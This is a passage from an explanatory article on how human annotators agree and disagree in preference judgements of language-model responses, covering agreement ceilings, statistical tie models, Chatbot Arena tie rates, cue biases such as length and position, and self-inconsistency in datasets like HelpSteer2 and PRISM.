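In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. This figure does not measure how often crowdworkers agreed with each other. It comes from about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 5 points, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. However, their dataset excluded comparisons on which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have made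 agreement easier.

Newer figures vary even more. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students judge 300 pairs of Chinese responses, with ties allowed. Any two students agreed 77% to 80% of the time. In the dementia study, kappa ranged from 0.78 for an easy comparison between models to 0.43 for a close one.

In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare finished pieces of work from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71% of the time. *MKA* (2026), another test on professional tasks, uses GDPval's agreement metric, but its raters instead checked whether an output met objective criteria, such as a calculated value falling within a set tolerance. They agreed 99.8% of the time.

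### Why these figures do not form a ranking

Agreement depends on the material as well as the annotators, so these figures don't show that Jin and colleagues' students were better annotators than GDPval's experts. Jin and colleagues drew responses from 65 models, the largest several hundred times the size of the smallest. They sorted the responses to each prompt into five clusters and took one from each, which probably left few pairs of similar responses. They compared their result with a range of 60% to 75% in earlier work, but the way they selected pairs could explain the improvement.

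Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged these separately. One likely reason is that people weigh the two differently when a response is more helpful but less safe. Separate questions remove that source of disagreement, but someone still has to decide how to combine the answers.

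Pooling ratings of different qualities can also overstate how far annotators agree. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators rated answers on several qualities. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness but between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevance, structural clarity and keeping to the scope of the question. For all the ratings combined it was 0.54, which is higher than the average of the separate figures. This is because some qualities receive higher ratings than others, and annotators who reproduce that pattern appear to agree even if they disagree about individual answers.

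A fair comparison needs the same items, similar annotators and the same set of possible answers. Zhao and colleagues came close to this in their study of paintings by converting each expert's separate ratings into "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" before comparing the two formats. Fleiss' kappa was then 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings, a much smaller advantage for direct comparisons than in the raw figures.

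### How removing disputed pairs raises agreement

Suppose three annotators judge 1,000 pairs and must choose one response from each. They are unanimous on 600 and split 2 to 1 on 400. Their average agreement is (600 + 400/3) / 1,000, or 73%. If the team then removes half of the disputed pairs, agreement rises to (600 + 200/3) / 800, or 83%, even though no annotator has changed an answer.

Removing the pairs on which annotators disagree raises the measured agreement, but new annotators may not agree as often on the remaining pairs. In the extreme case where three people choose by tossing coins, they will be unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs. A team that keeps only those pairs can report 100% agreement, but a fourth person tossing a coin will match the label about half the time. To measure how repeatable filtered labels are, the team needs new judgements from people whose answers weren't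 used in the filtering.

HelpSteer2 shows how much filtering can go into a published agreement figure. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness after quality checks, and a further figure of 0.791. They say that they and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations at various stages. The released dataset leaves out samples with high disagreement.

*Diverging Preferences*, which also covers the pairs missing from the release, calculated each annotator's preference from the difference between their scores for the two responses and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. For MultiPref, whose annotators compared responses directly, the figure was 0.268. Filtering explains only part of the drop from 0.791 to 0.389, because the higher figure measures agreement on ratings of single responses, and subtracting one rating from another combines the errors in both. The effect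 of filtering is clearer in HelpSteer2-Preference, where filtering alone raised kappa by almost 0.4.

Readers of a dataset's documentation should therefore ask how many pairs and answers the team removed before calculating the agreement figure, especially if the claim is about close pairs.

### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement among annotators limits how well any model can predict their labels. Suppose each annotator independently picks the majority's preferred response in a pair with probability p. A model does best by always picking that response too, and it then matches one annotator's label with probability p, which is the agreement ceiling for that pair.

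Nobody observes p directly, but it determines how often annotators agree. Two annotators match if both pick the majority side, with probability p², or both pick the other side, with probability (1−p)². If every pair is equally hard, the agreement rate a is therefore

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 75% gives a ceiling of 85%.

But suppose that annotators are unanimous on half of the pairs and choose at random on the other half. They agree on all of the first half and on 50% of the second, so overall agreement is again 75%. A model can now predict every label in the first half but only 50% of those in the second, so the ceiling on its accuracy is also 75%.

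| | All pairs equally hard | Half unanimous, half coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 75% | 75% |
| Ceiling against one annotator's label | 85% | 75% |
| Ceiling against the majority of three | 94% | 75% |
| Pairs on which four annotators split 2 to 2 | 9% | 19% |

These are the two extremes. For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is highest when all pairs are equally hard, and it can never be lower than the agreement rate. The ceiling lies between 60% and 72% when agreement is 60%, and between 80% and 89% when agreement is 80%.

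*Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) argues that agreement between human raters effectively sets a ceiling on a model's accuracy, yet reports that GPT-4 exceeded it when sorting answers into three classes. This can happen because a model that always gives the majority answer will match a single rater more often than two raters match each other, unless every item is unanimous or evenly split. A model can therefore exceed the human agreement rate without being a better judge than people are.

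Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labellers from their own training group 72.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which those labellers agreed with each other. If all the pairs were equally hard, the ceiling on accuracy was about 84%, and the models had more than 11 points left to gain. If the labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the models had already reached the ceiling.

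A team can find out which case is closer by having several people judge a sample of the pairs. In a similar check by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. That agreement would be expected to rise to 78% if all pairs were equally hard and labellers and researchers were equally reliable, and to stay at 72% if every pair were either unanimous or a coin flip. The result suggests that many pairs were moderately hard, although it comes from a subset of the data, and a range of mixtures between the two extremes could also produce it.

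A team can also estimate the ceiling by measuring how often individual annotators match the majority. *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024) did this for a German version of MT-Bench. People agreed with each other 56% of the time, and the estimated ceiling for agreement between people and GPT-4 was 59%. Unlike the formula, this method works when annotators have more than two options. However, it overestimates the ceiling if an annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, especially on a small panel.

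The ceiling also applies only when the model isn't given the annotator's identity. If Carla always prefers the shorter response and Ana the longer one, a model that is given the identity of the annotator whose label it must predict can be right every time, even though the two never agree.

A ceiling measures how predictable the labels are, not how often they are right. If hurried annotators miss the word "eighteen" in the paracetamol answer and split evenly, the ceiling on that pair is 50%, and a judge that always picks the safe dose will score 50%. The ceiling may rise if people take more care. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have raised agreement partly because one researcher pointed out something another had missed, and partly because one gave way.

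## What happens to the judgements as two responses become more alike

The closer two responses are in quality, the more an annotator's choice depends on her mood, how carefully she reads and which response she sees first. A model from 1920s psychology predicts how choices approach an even split as the difference in quality shrinks, and later extensions predict how often people will declare a tie. Votes on Chatbot Arena only partly follow these predictions, because voters also declare ties when a question is so easy that a weak model answers it as well as a strong one.

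### Two varying impressions

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) describes how people compare things such as weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. The same person can give different answers about the same two samples on different occasions. Thurstone concluded that a sample seems a little better on some occasions and a little worse on others, and that people choose whichever sample seems better at that moment.

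Suppose Ana's impressions of response B to the egg question average 7 out of 10, her impressions of response A average 6, and both have a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between the two impressions averages 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1.41, so B makes the better impression 76% of the time. This falls to 56% if the averages are 6.2 and 6, and to 50% if they are equal. Ana's impressions vary by the same amount in all three cases, but that variation reverses a small gap more often than a large one.

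In general, if S is the average impression, σ its standard deviation and ρ the correlation between the two impressions, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_A - S_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability using the normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model works in the same way but uses a logistic distribution, in which extreme differences are somewhat more common. Under Bradley-Terry, two annotators judging independently agree 79% of the time on a pair with a score gap of 2, 61% of the time at a gap of 1, and 50.5% of the time at a gap of 0.2.

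Vote shares are an imperfect guide to differences in quality because they also depend on how much people's impressions vary, which is the denominator of the formula. An annotator who half understands a technical answer may find it impressive on one reading and poor on the next, which makes a real difference in quality harder to detect. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens. The quality gap between the second and third is 1.5 times the gap between the first and second, but impressions of the later specimens also vary more. People would therefore choose the better specimen 71% of the time in both comparisons.

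The correlation matters when responses share most of their wording. Thurstone points out that someone in a generous mood will think better of both samples, so the two impressions rise and fall together. If Ana dislikes bullet points today and both responses use them, her dislike cancels out. With standard deviations of 1 and a gap of 0.3, annotators choose the better response 58% of the time if there is no correlation and 75% of the time if the correlation is 0.9. Similar wording can therefore make a small difference easier to judge, as long as the annotator notices it.

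A contrast effect works in the opposite direction, because an unusually good sample can make the one beside it look worse. Shi and colleagues found a similar effect with audio clips, which got lower ratings beside better ones. Thurstone expected contrast to be slight when the samples differed little, so it probably distorts judgements of close pairs less than judgements of very unequal ones.

He derived the formula for one person judging the same pair many times. He thought it would also hold for a group in which each person judges once, provided that prejudices about particular features didn't split the group. People who build preference datasets rarely check this condition. If half of the annotators always prefer the shorter answer and the other half the longer one, the votes divide evenly even though no annotator's impression varies.

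### When people call a tie

Thurstone's law allows no "equal" answers, because it assumes that any difference between the two impressions, however small, produces a choice. Thurstone thought this was probably not quite right for very small differences. According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), Glenn and David added a threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960, and Rao and Kupper did the same for the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. If the difference between the impressions is below the threshold, the person answers "equal".

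Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote Rao and Kupper's reason, which is that some judges' perception is "not sharp enough" to detect small differences. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, and η is the threshold, the Rao-Kupper probabilities are

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(d-\eta))}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(d+\eta)}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

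With a threshold of zero, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With a threshold of 0.5 and two equally good responses, 38% of people would choose A, 38% would choose B and 24% would call a tie, so about three quarters would still choose one.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement. The ratio of A's wins to B's wins should depend only on their scores, exactly as in Bradley-Terry, and the chance of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. That gives

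$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

where ν controls how common ties are. In the table below, ν is 0.65, which gives the same tie rate for equal responses as a Rao-Kupper threshold of 0.5.

| Score gap | Rao-Kupper: A / B / tie | Davidson: A / B / tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% / 38% / 24% | 38% / 38% / 24% |
| 0.2 | 43% / 33% / 24% | 42% / 34% / 24% |
| 1 | 62% / 18% / 20% | 57% / 21% / 22% |
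| 2 | 82% / 8% / 11% | 73% / 10% / 17% |
| 4 | 97% / 1% / 2% | 90% / 2% / 8% |

In both models, the tie rate hardly changes between a gap of 0 and a gap of 0.2, so a team can't use it to tell equal responses from slightly unequal ones. The same tie rate, such as 24%, can also come from different gaps, because the threshold depends on the annotators and the instructions. Chen and colleagues, who use these models to train on tied pairs, assume that equal responses tie half the time, which corresponds to a threshold of about 1.1.

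The effect of dropping ties on the estimated score gap depends on the model. Under Davidson's model, the remaining votes follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so the gap is unchanged. Under Rao-Kupper, people call ties mainly when their impressions of the two responses are close, so the remaining votes make the gap look larger than it is. With a gap of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, A gets 92% of the remaining votes, compared with 88% under Bradley-Terry. At the same threshold, a team that drops the ties would overestimate a small gap by about a quarter.

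Counting each tie as half a win, rather than dropping it, shrinks the preference margin by multiplying it by the share of votes that were not ties. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Wilson Lee's analysis of Chatbot Arena, one in ten model pairs had a margin below 0.133 when ties were dropped, below 0.105 when ties counted as half a win, and below 0.093 when every tie counted against one of the two models.

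### Tie rates on Chatbot Arena

If the threshold models are right, language models that are closer in quality should tie more often. Lee's analysis fits this prediction, with a median tie rate of 11.4% overall and 21.1% in near-tie comparisons. Across the model pairs, each with at least 200 votes that picked a winner, the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575.

That correlation means differences in margin account for about a third of the variation in tie rates. Lee's main analysis covers 34 model pairs, and only six have margins of 0.10 or less, so the 21.1% may be the median of six numbers. (The tie analysis may use a slightly different set of pairs, since its lowest margins don't match those in the main analysis.) The direction of the effect is plausible, but the doubling of the tie rate is a rough estimate.

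The margins between some pairs of models seem to stay small as votes accumulate. Lee compared the margin after the first 50 votes on each pair with the final margin after at least 200. The early and final margins had a rank correlation of 0.93, and every pair with an early margin below 0.10 was still hard to separate at the end.

Near-tie comparisons are also common outside chat. In a dataset of human preferences between generated images, 14% of the comparisons with at least 10 votes had a margin of 0.10 or less. The figure was 41% for model pairs on a platform where people judge code and can run it before voting. Lee suggests that people consider readability, efficiency and the look of the resulting program as well as whether the code works. Some of these comparisons look close only by chance. If people prefer one model 70% of the time, that model will still get only 4 to 6 of 10 votes about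 a third of the time.

A much larger analysis suggests that the score gap only partly explains ties. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted 30 versions of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 language models. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. The Rao-Kupper model with one threshold for all pairs of language models had a typical error of about 104 ties per pair, with heavily sampled pairs counting for more. The Davidson model did slightly worse.

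Ameli and colleagues then let the threshold differ between pairs, calculating it from several extra numbers for each language model. With 20 such numbers, the typical error fell to 17. But a statistical model with thousands of adjustable numbers can match quirks in the data it was fitted to, so they also fitted their statistical models to 90% of the votes and predicted the rest. On those held-out votes, 10 extra numbers per language model cut the error from 67 to 32, while 20 cut it only to 66.

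The version with 10 numbers shows that some pairs of language models tie more often than their scores imply. One possible reason is that certain models give similar answers, perhaps because developers trained them on similar data. Another is that users asked different questions in the months when different models were on the site. The choice of version matters little for a team that only wants a ranking, because all 30 versions ranked the language models in nearly the same order (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was never below 0.96).

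### Draws on easy questions

Tie rates also depend on what people ask. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will probably both say Paris, and the vote will be a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that most draws on sites like Arena are of this kind, and that ranking systems misinterpret them.

Many such rankings descend from Elo, the chess rating system, which treats a draw as evidence that the players are equally good. After a draw, it moves points from the higher-rated model to the lower-rated one. If two models are 100 points apart and the step size is 32, one draw moves about 4.5 points. This makes sense in chess, but much less sense when the question is so easy that both models are likely to give the same answer, such as what the capital of France is.

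Tang and colleagues tested the idea on three public datasets of about 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 Arena votes. They went through the votes in chronological order, predicted each outcome from the current ratings, and then updated the ratings. When they skipped the updates for draws, accuracy improved by a relative 3.0% for Elo and by 0.5% to 1.1% for three other rating systems. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

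The gains are small in absolute terms. On the dataset of search-based models, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%, with draws still among the outcomes to predict. The experiment tested only a full update for draws and no update. It shows that the usual update gives draws too much weight, but a smaller update might have worked better than either. A draw may therefore still carry some information about how close two models are.

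Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity, which usually have one right answer. If 35% of votes are normally draws, a ratio of 1.37 raises that to about 48%. Among the other ratings, only the highest subjectivity rating made a significant difference, with fewer draws. The ratings came only from GPT-4.1, and voters may not find the same queries easy.

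The gap between the models' ratings mattered much less. Tang and colleagues grouped all 106,000 votes in the largest dataset by the size of the gap. The chance of a draw was about the same in every group except the tenth with the largest gaps, where it was 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Lee's tie rates nearly double when models are close, while Tang and colleagues find that closeness hardly affects the draw rate. The difference in method doesn't fully explain this disagreement. Lee averages over many prompts, while Tang and colleagues look at single votes, where differences between queries outweigh differences between models. But Tang and colleagues also group thousands of votes by rating gap, so the draw rate in each group is an average over many prompts too. If closer models tied much more often, the groups with smaller gaps would have much higher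 draw rates.

A better explanation is that the models in Tang and colleagues' data were nearly all closely matched. In Lee's data, at the median margin of 0.32, the better model wins 82% of the votes that pick a winner. In Tang and colleagues' largest dataset, the rating systems correctly predicted the winner in about 61% of such votes. If the ratings were roughly accurate, the favourite had a much smaller advantage in a typical comparison than in Lee's data.

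The threshold models predict little change in the tie rate over such a narrow range. With a Rao-Kupper threshold of 0.8, which suits a dataset where draws make up about a third of the votes, the tie rate is 38% for equal models, 36% at a gap of 0.5 and 31% at a gap of 1. It drops sharply only after that, to 17% at a gap of 2. A slight fall in the top tenth is about what these figures predict if few gaps were larger than 1. Tang and colleagues don't report the distribution of gaps, so this is an inference, and errors in the ratings would also flatten the relationship.

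The results fit together even better if the threshold applies to responses rather than models, since voters see only responses. Two models differ more on some prompts than on others. With the threshold again at 0.5, the Rao-Kupper model predicts the following for three pairs of models.

| How the responses compare | Votes for A | Votes for B | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good on every prompt | 38% | 38% | 24% |
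| A better by 2 on half the prompts, B better by 2 on the other half | 45% | 45% | 11% |
| A better by 2 on half the prompts, equal on the other half | 60% | 23% | 18% |

The first two rows both have a preference margin of zero, but only the first consists of close pairs. A higher tie rate suggests close pairs, so it can help tell these cases apart. In the third row, model A is clearly better, yet easy prompts still produce plenty of ties. Adding more easy prompts to a test would raise the tie rate and shrink A's lead without any change in the models.

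Arena data cannot show directly whether a tie is due to the prompt or the voter. Lee found that almost every vote on a given pair of models concerned a different prompt, so there is rarely a second voter to compare with. In the MT-Bench votes that Zheng and colleagues collected, several people judged the same responses. The first-turn agreement rates with and without ties imply that about 21% of individual votes were ties and that two people both called a tie on about 9% of comparisons. If every pair of responses had the same chance of a tie, the second figure would be only about 4.6%. Ties therefore cluster on particular pairs, as one would expect if they depend on the responses and the question, but one person's tie is still weak evidence that a second person would call one.

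Tie rates from different sources are not directly comparable, because the models and questions differ and the researchers may have treated "both bad" votes differently. The median tie rate was 11.4% in Lee's analysis, while ties made up 20.4% of all votes in Ameli and colleagues' data and between 30% and 40% in Tang and colleagues' datasets. A team that wants to use ties as evidence of closeness should compare models on the same prompts, with the same buttons and similar annotators.

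### What decides the choice when quality doesn't

Suppose people have a mild preference for whichever response is on the left, worth 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the quality gap between two responses is 2, the better one wins 91% of the time on the left and 85% on the right. If there is no gap, the response on the left wins 57% of the time. If the better response is ahead by only 0.2 and appears on the right, it wins 48% of the time, so people choose the worse one slightly more often.

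The same arithmetic applies to length, formatting, a confident tone or anything else that attracts people without making a response better. Such a cue can determine which of two similar responses the majority prefers, even if it hardly matters when one response is clearly better. Randomising the order of the responses removes the average effect of position, but a model that always writes longer answers still has that advantage in every comparison.

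Letting people call a tie doesn't remove the effect of a cue such as length, because people call a tie when they notice no overall difference, and a difference in length is easy to notice. For two equally good responses, with a tie threshold of 0.5 and a cue worth 0.3, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that 45% of people will choose the response favoured by the cue, 31% will choose the other and 24% will call a tie. Among those who pick a winner, 59% choose the favoured response, slightly more than would in a forced choice.

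Direct evidence about people is weaker than the arithmetic might suggest. The HelpSteer2-Preference team and Dsouza and Kovatchev found opposite position preferences, and differences in quality may explain both. Tang and colleagues cite Wu and Aji, who found that a single Elo score gives too much weight to fluent writing and too little to factual correctness. This error is especially worrying when two responses look alike and one contains a false statement.

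People call fewer draws on very subjective queries. When they judge two poems, for example, they have no answer key and presumably choose according to taste. They can therefore firmly prefer one of two responses that are equal by every criterion in the guidelines. If the team never asks for reasons, it will misread these preferences as differences in quality.

A team can measure a cue's effect by changing only that cue. To test length, it can take a set of responses, write longer versions that add no information, and ask people to compare each with the original. Any consistent preference then comes from the length or the padding. To test position, it can show each pair in one order to some people and in the reverse order to others. A team can also use a statistical model to estimate a cue's effect from ordinary comparisons. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs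 and Statistical Choice Models* does this for position by fitting one shared position term alongside the features it studies. This works for position because the team controls the order. Length is harder to adjust for afterwards because longer answers are sometimes better.

### Comparing a model with itself

If a team shows annotators two copies of the same response, the correct answer is a tie. If there is no tie button, the team can see from the annotators' clicks whether they habitually choose the left or the right. Identical pairs are easy to make and help the team catch careless annotators, but the team learns little from them about how annotators judge responses that are similar but not identical, because anyone who reads both copies can see that they are the same.

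Comparing two sets of responses from the same model is more informative. Most chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two quite different answers, and one may well be better. Over many prompts, though, neither set has an advantage, so the true preference margin is zero. If annotators consistently favour one set, there is a fault in the procedure. For example, the team may have failed to randomise the order, or the display may cut off longer answers in one column.

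The tie rate between two responses from the same model is a useful baseline. Suppose people call a tie on 24% of pairs when both responses come from model A, and on 23% when one comes from A and the other from a new version of A. If the remaining votes divide evenly, responses from the two versions differ about as much as two responses from A do. If the remaining votes divide evenly but the tie rate drops to 12%, the new version has probably become better on some prompts and worse on others, which the overall result doesn't show.

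Chance alone can make identical models score quite differently. If two copies of a model are compared in 100 votes that each pick a winner, one copy will win by 60 to 40 or more about 6% of the time. Suppose the two copies enter a public leaderboard under different names, and each receives 1,000 such votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known. Their Elo ratings will typically end up about 12 points apart. If a developer enters five identical copies and publishes only the best result, the published rating will be about 13 points too high on average, even if every vote is honest.

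## Finding out why annotators split on a pair

Suppose ten people compare two dinner suggestions, an omelette and a lentil soup. None of them minds which they get, and five choose each. Another ten people compare "Take an aspirin" with "See a doctor" as advice for someone in pain. Five strongly prefer the direct answer, and the other five strongly prefer the cautious one. Both votes are split 5 to 5, but only the first pair is a real tie, because everyone who judged the second pair thinks one response is clearly better.

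A tie button or a question about preference strength would help tell these cases apart. The first ten annotators should choose a tie or "slightly better", and the second ten should choose "much better". The second ten can also give specific reasons, which will conflict, while the first ten will probably write something vague.

The best evidence comes from showing the same people the same pair again. Indifferent people who click at random repeat their earlier choice half the time, so about five of the first ten will do so. All of the second ten will. In general, let p be the probability that a particular person chooses response A. If her second answer doesn't depend on remembering her first, then

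$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{inter-annotator agreement} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where Var(p) is how much p varies from person to person. For the dinners, everyone has a p of 0.5, both agreement rates are 50%, and the difference is zero. For the medical advice, half the people have a p of 1 and half have a p of 0. Self-agreement is then 100%, agreement between different people is still 50%, and the variance is 0.25.

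Most real pairs fall in between. If, over many pairs, people match their own earlier answers 75% of the time and other people's answers 65% of the time, then 25 of the 35 percentage points of disagreement between people come from individuals whose choices vary, and only 10 from lasting differences between individuals.

Few datasets allow this calculation because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. Researchers have therefore had to rely on other evidence.

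### Opposed preferences in two public datasets

*Diverging Preferences* classified a pair in MultiPref or HelpSteer2 as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, a difference of 1 point between an annotator's two ratings counted as a slight preference, and a difference of 2 or more counted as a significant one. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's diverge.

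The definition leaves out pairs on which everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference, which are the ratings indifferent annotators should give. The two percentages therefore suggest that much disagreement arises because people notice a difference but disagree about whether it is an improvement. They don't estimate how often people split because two responses are close.

However, a single strong preference is enough for a pair to count as diverging, even if three annotators slightly prefer response A and the fourth clicks "B is significantly better" by mistake. Under a stricter definition, which requires a significant preference on each side, 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Careless clicking can also produce these pairs. If four people pressed MultiPref's five buttons at random, 31% of pairs would meet the stricter definition.

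Reading the pairs gives stronger evidence. The researchers examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
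| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more appealing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do something | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
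| Two kinds of refusal | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake is there, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list consistently. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where labels counted as agreeing only if the full set of causes matched exactly. That is reasonable agreement on a hard task, but the causes are still the researchers' interpretation of why other people disagreed. The samples are also small, so a difference such as 38% against 44% means little.

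Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and the other 53. Earlier work found that annotators favour longer answers on average, but an average can hide a large group who want shorter ones. For such a pair, the average may be a slight preference for the longer answer that no individual annotator holds.

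Errors are a different matter, because one side may simply be wrong. Some annotators notice a mistake and others don't, or they notice it and disagree about its importance. (Mistakes that everyone misses don't show up here.)

LLM judges mostly fail to detect when annotators are split. The researchers used a judge prompt designed for Arena-style comparisons, and the judge named a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, 73.1% of the pairs whose annotators agreed on a winner, and 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators called a tie. It therefore named a winner less often when most annotators saw a tie, but not when they disagreed about which response was better. On HelpSteer2 it named a winner somewhat less often on diverging pairs (57.3%) than on agreed ones (64.6%), but the difference was modest. Standard reward models have the same weakness.

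The judge can be right to name a winner, since three of the four annotators may prefer the response it picks. But when one response in a diverging pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. A model will therefore lose points if its developer's policy is to refuse whenever some people object.

Each annotator judged a pair only once, so neither dataset shows whether people would hold the same opposed views a week later.

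### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at whether individuals are consistent with themselves. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who asked people the same political questions at different times and found that their answers correlated poorly. Many answers seemed to be non-attitudes, with no opinion behind them. Later work found that responses shift considerably when a survey offers "don't know".

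A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. In classic experiments, people chose A over B but gave B the higher value on a numerical scale. Something similar may explain why Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators often expressed different preferences in the two formats. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information, but it may change with the wording of the question.

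Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in data that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* from 1,500 people talking to 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The site recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. Each later message brought two replies from the participant's top-rated model, which Kirk and colleagues found to be more alike than replies from different models.

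Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply, from the same model and to the same message, differed by at least 15 points, and by 35 on average. They sorted the cases into four types.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example, with the two scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A correct answer about burying a geocache (89, 15) | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
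| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model (87, 54) | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, misreading or a faulty task | A reply that only repeats the user's message (47, 1) | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | Agreement with a user's political claim (63, 85) | 1 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

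The greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100 is an example of a non-attitude. In the Kanye West example, the person may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other, and both views are reasonable.

These counts don't measure how common each type is. Ghafouri and colleagues included only cases with inconsistent scores, so a person who scored the same greeting 70 all three times isn't counted. The classification also depends on whether the researchers could think of a plausible preference about the content. They report that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic exchanges were non-attitudes, but this follows almost directly from how they defined the type.

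Also, these are ratings rather than choices between responses. If someone rates a reply 80 today and 60 tomorrow, but rates the other reply 10 points lower each time, her preference hasn't changed.

Some of the scores may come from the same occasion, not from different ones as Ghafouri and colleagues suppose. One participant thanked a model for its advice and gave 100 and 50 to identical replies about "better investing your money". She is unlikely to have held the same conversation twice. More probably, the model produced the same reply twice and she saw both copies on one screen. Different models also give identical replies in the same turn. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) counts 25 opening turns in PRISM in which two versions of Claude did so.

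If the copies were side by side, the participant may have moved the sliders apart to mark which one she was choosing, not because she had changed her mind. Preference pairs made from her ratings would still wrongly record a strong preference between two identical texts.

### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues give two figures for inconsistency in PRISM that seem hard to reconcile. In 136 (19.9%) of 683 near-duplicate pairs, each pair scored by one person, the two scores differ by at least 15 points. Yet they also report that the median annotator is inconsistent on 56.4% of her own pairs.

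The figures seem to differ because they come from different sets of pairs. A robustness check in the same paper covers 43,933 pairs from 1,396 annotators, and 54.9% of those pairs are inconsistent, which fits a median of 56.4%. The 683 pairs are too few to give each of those annotators a rate. For PluriHarms, the other dataset in the paper, the overall rate (35.7%) and the median (36.7%) nearly match, and both fit a single set of 673 pairs.

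The larger PRISM set matches similar messages rather than identical replies. Every message brought several replies, so the set probably consists mostly of different replies to the same message. A 15-point gap between those replies is what one would expect from someone with a preference. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), PRISM participants gave an average score of 81.7 to the responses they chose and 54.1 to the rest.

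The 56.4% is therefore not the rate at which people contradict themselves. Even 19.9% is a doubtful estimate of that rate, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. Calculating a proper self-agreement rate would also require knowing how many identical replies people scored consistently.

### Changing the wording of a question

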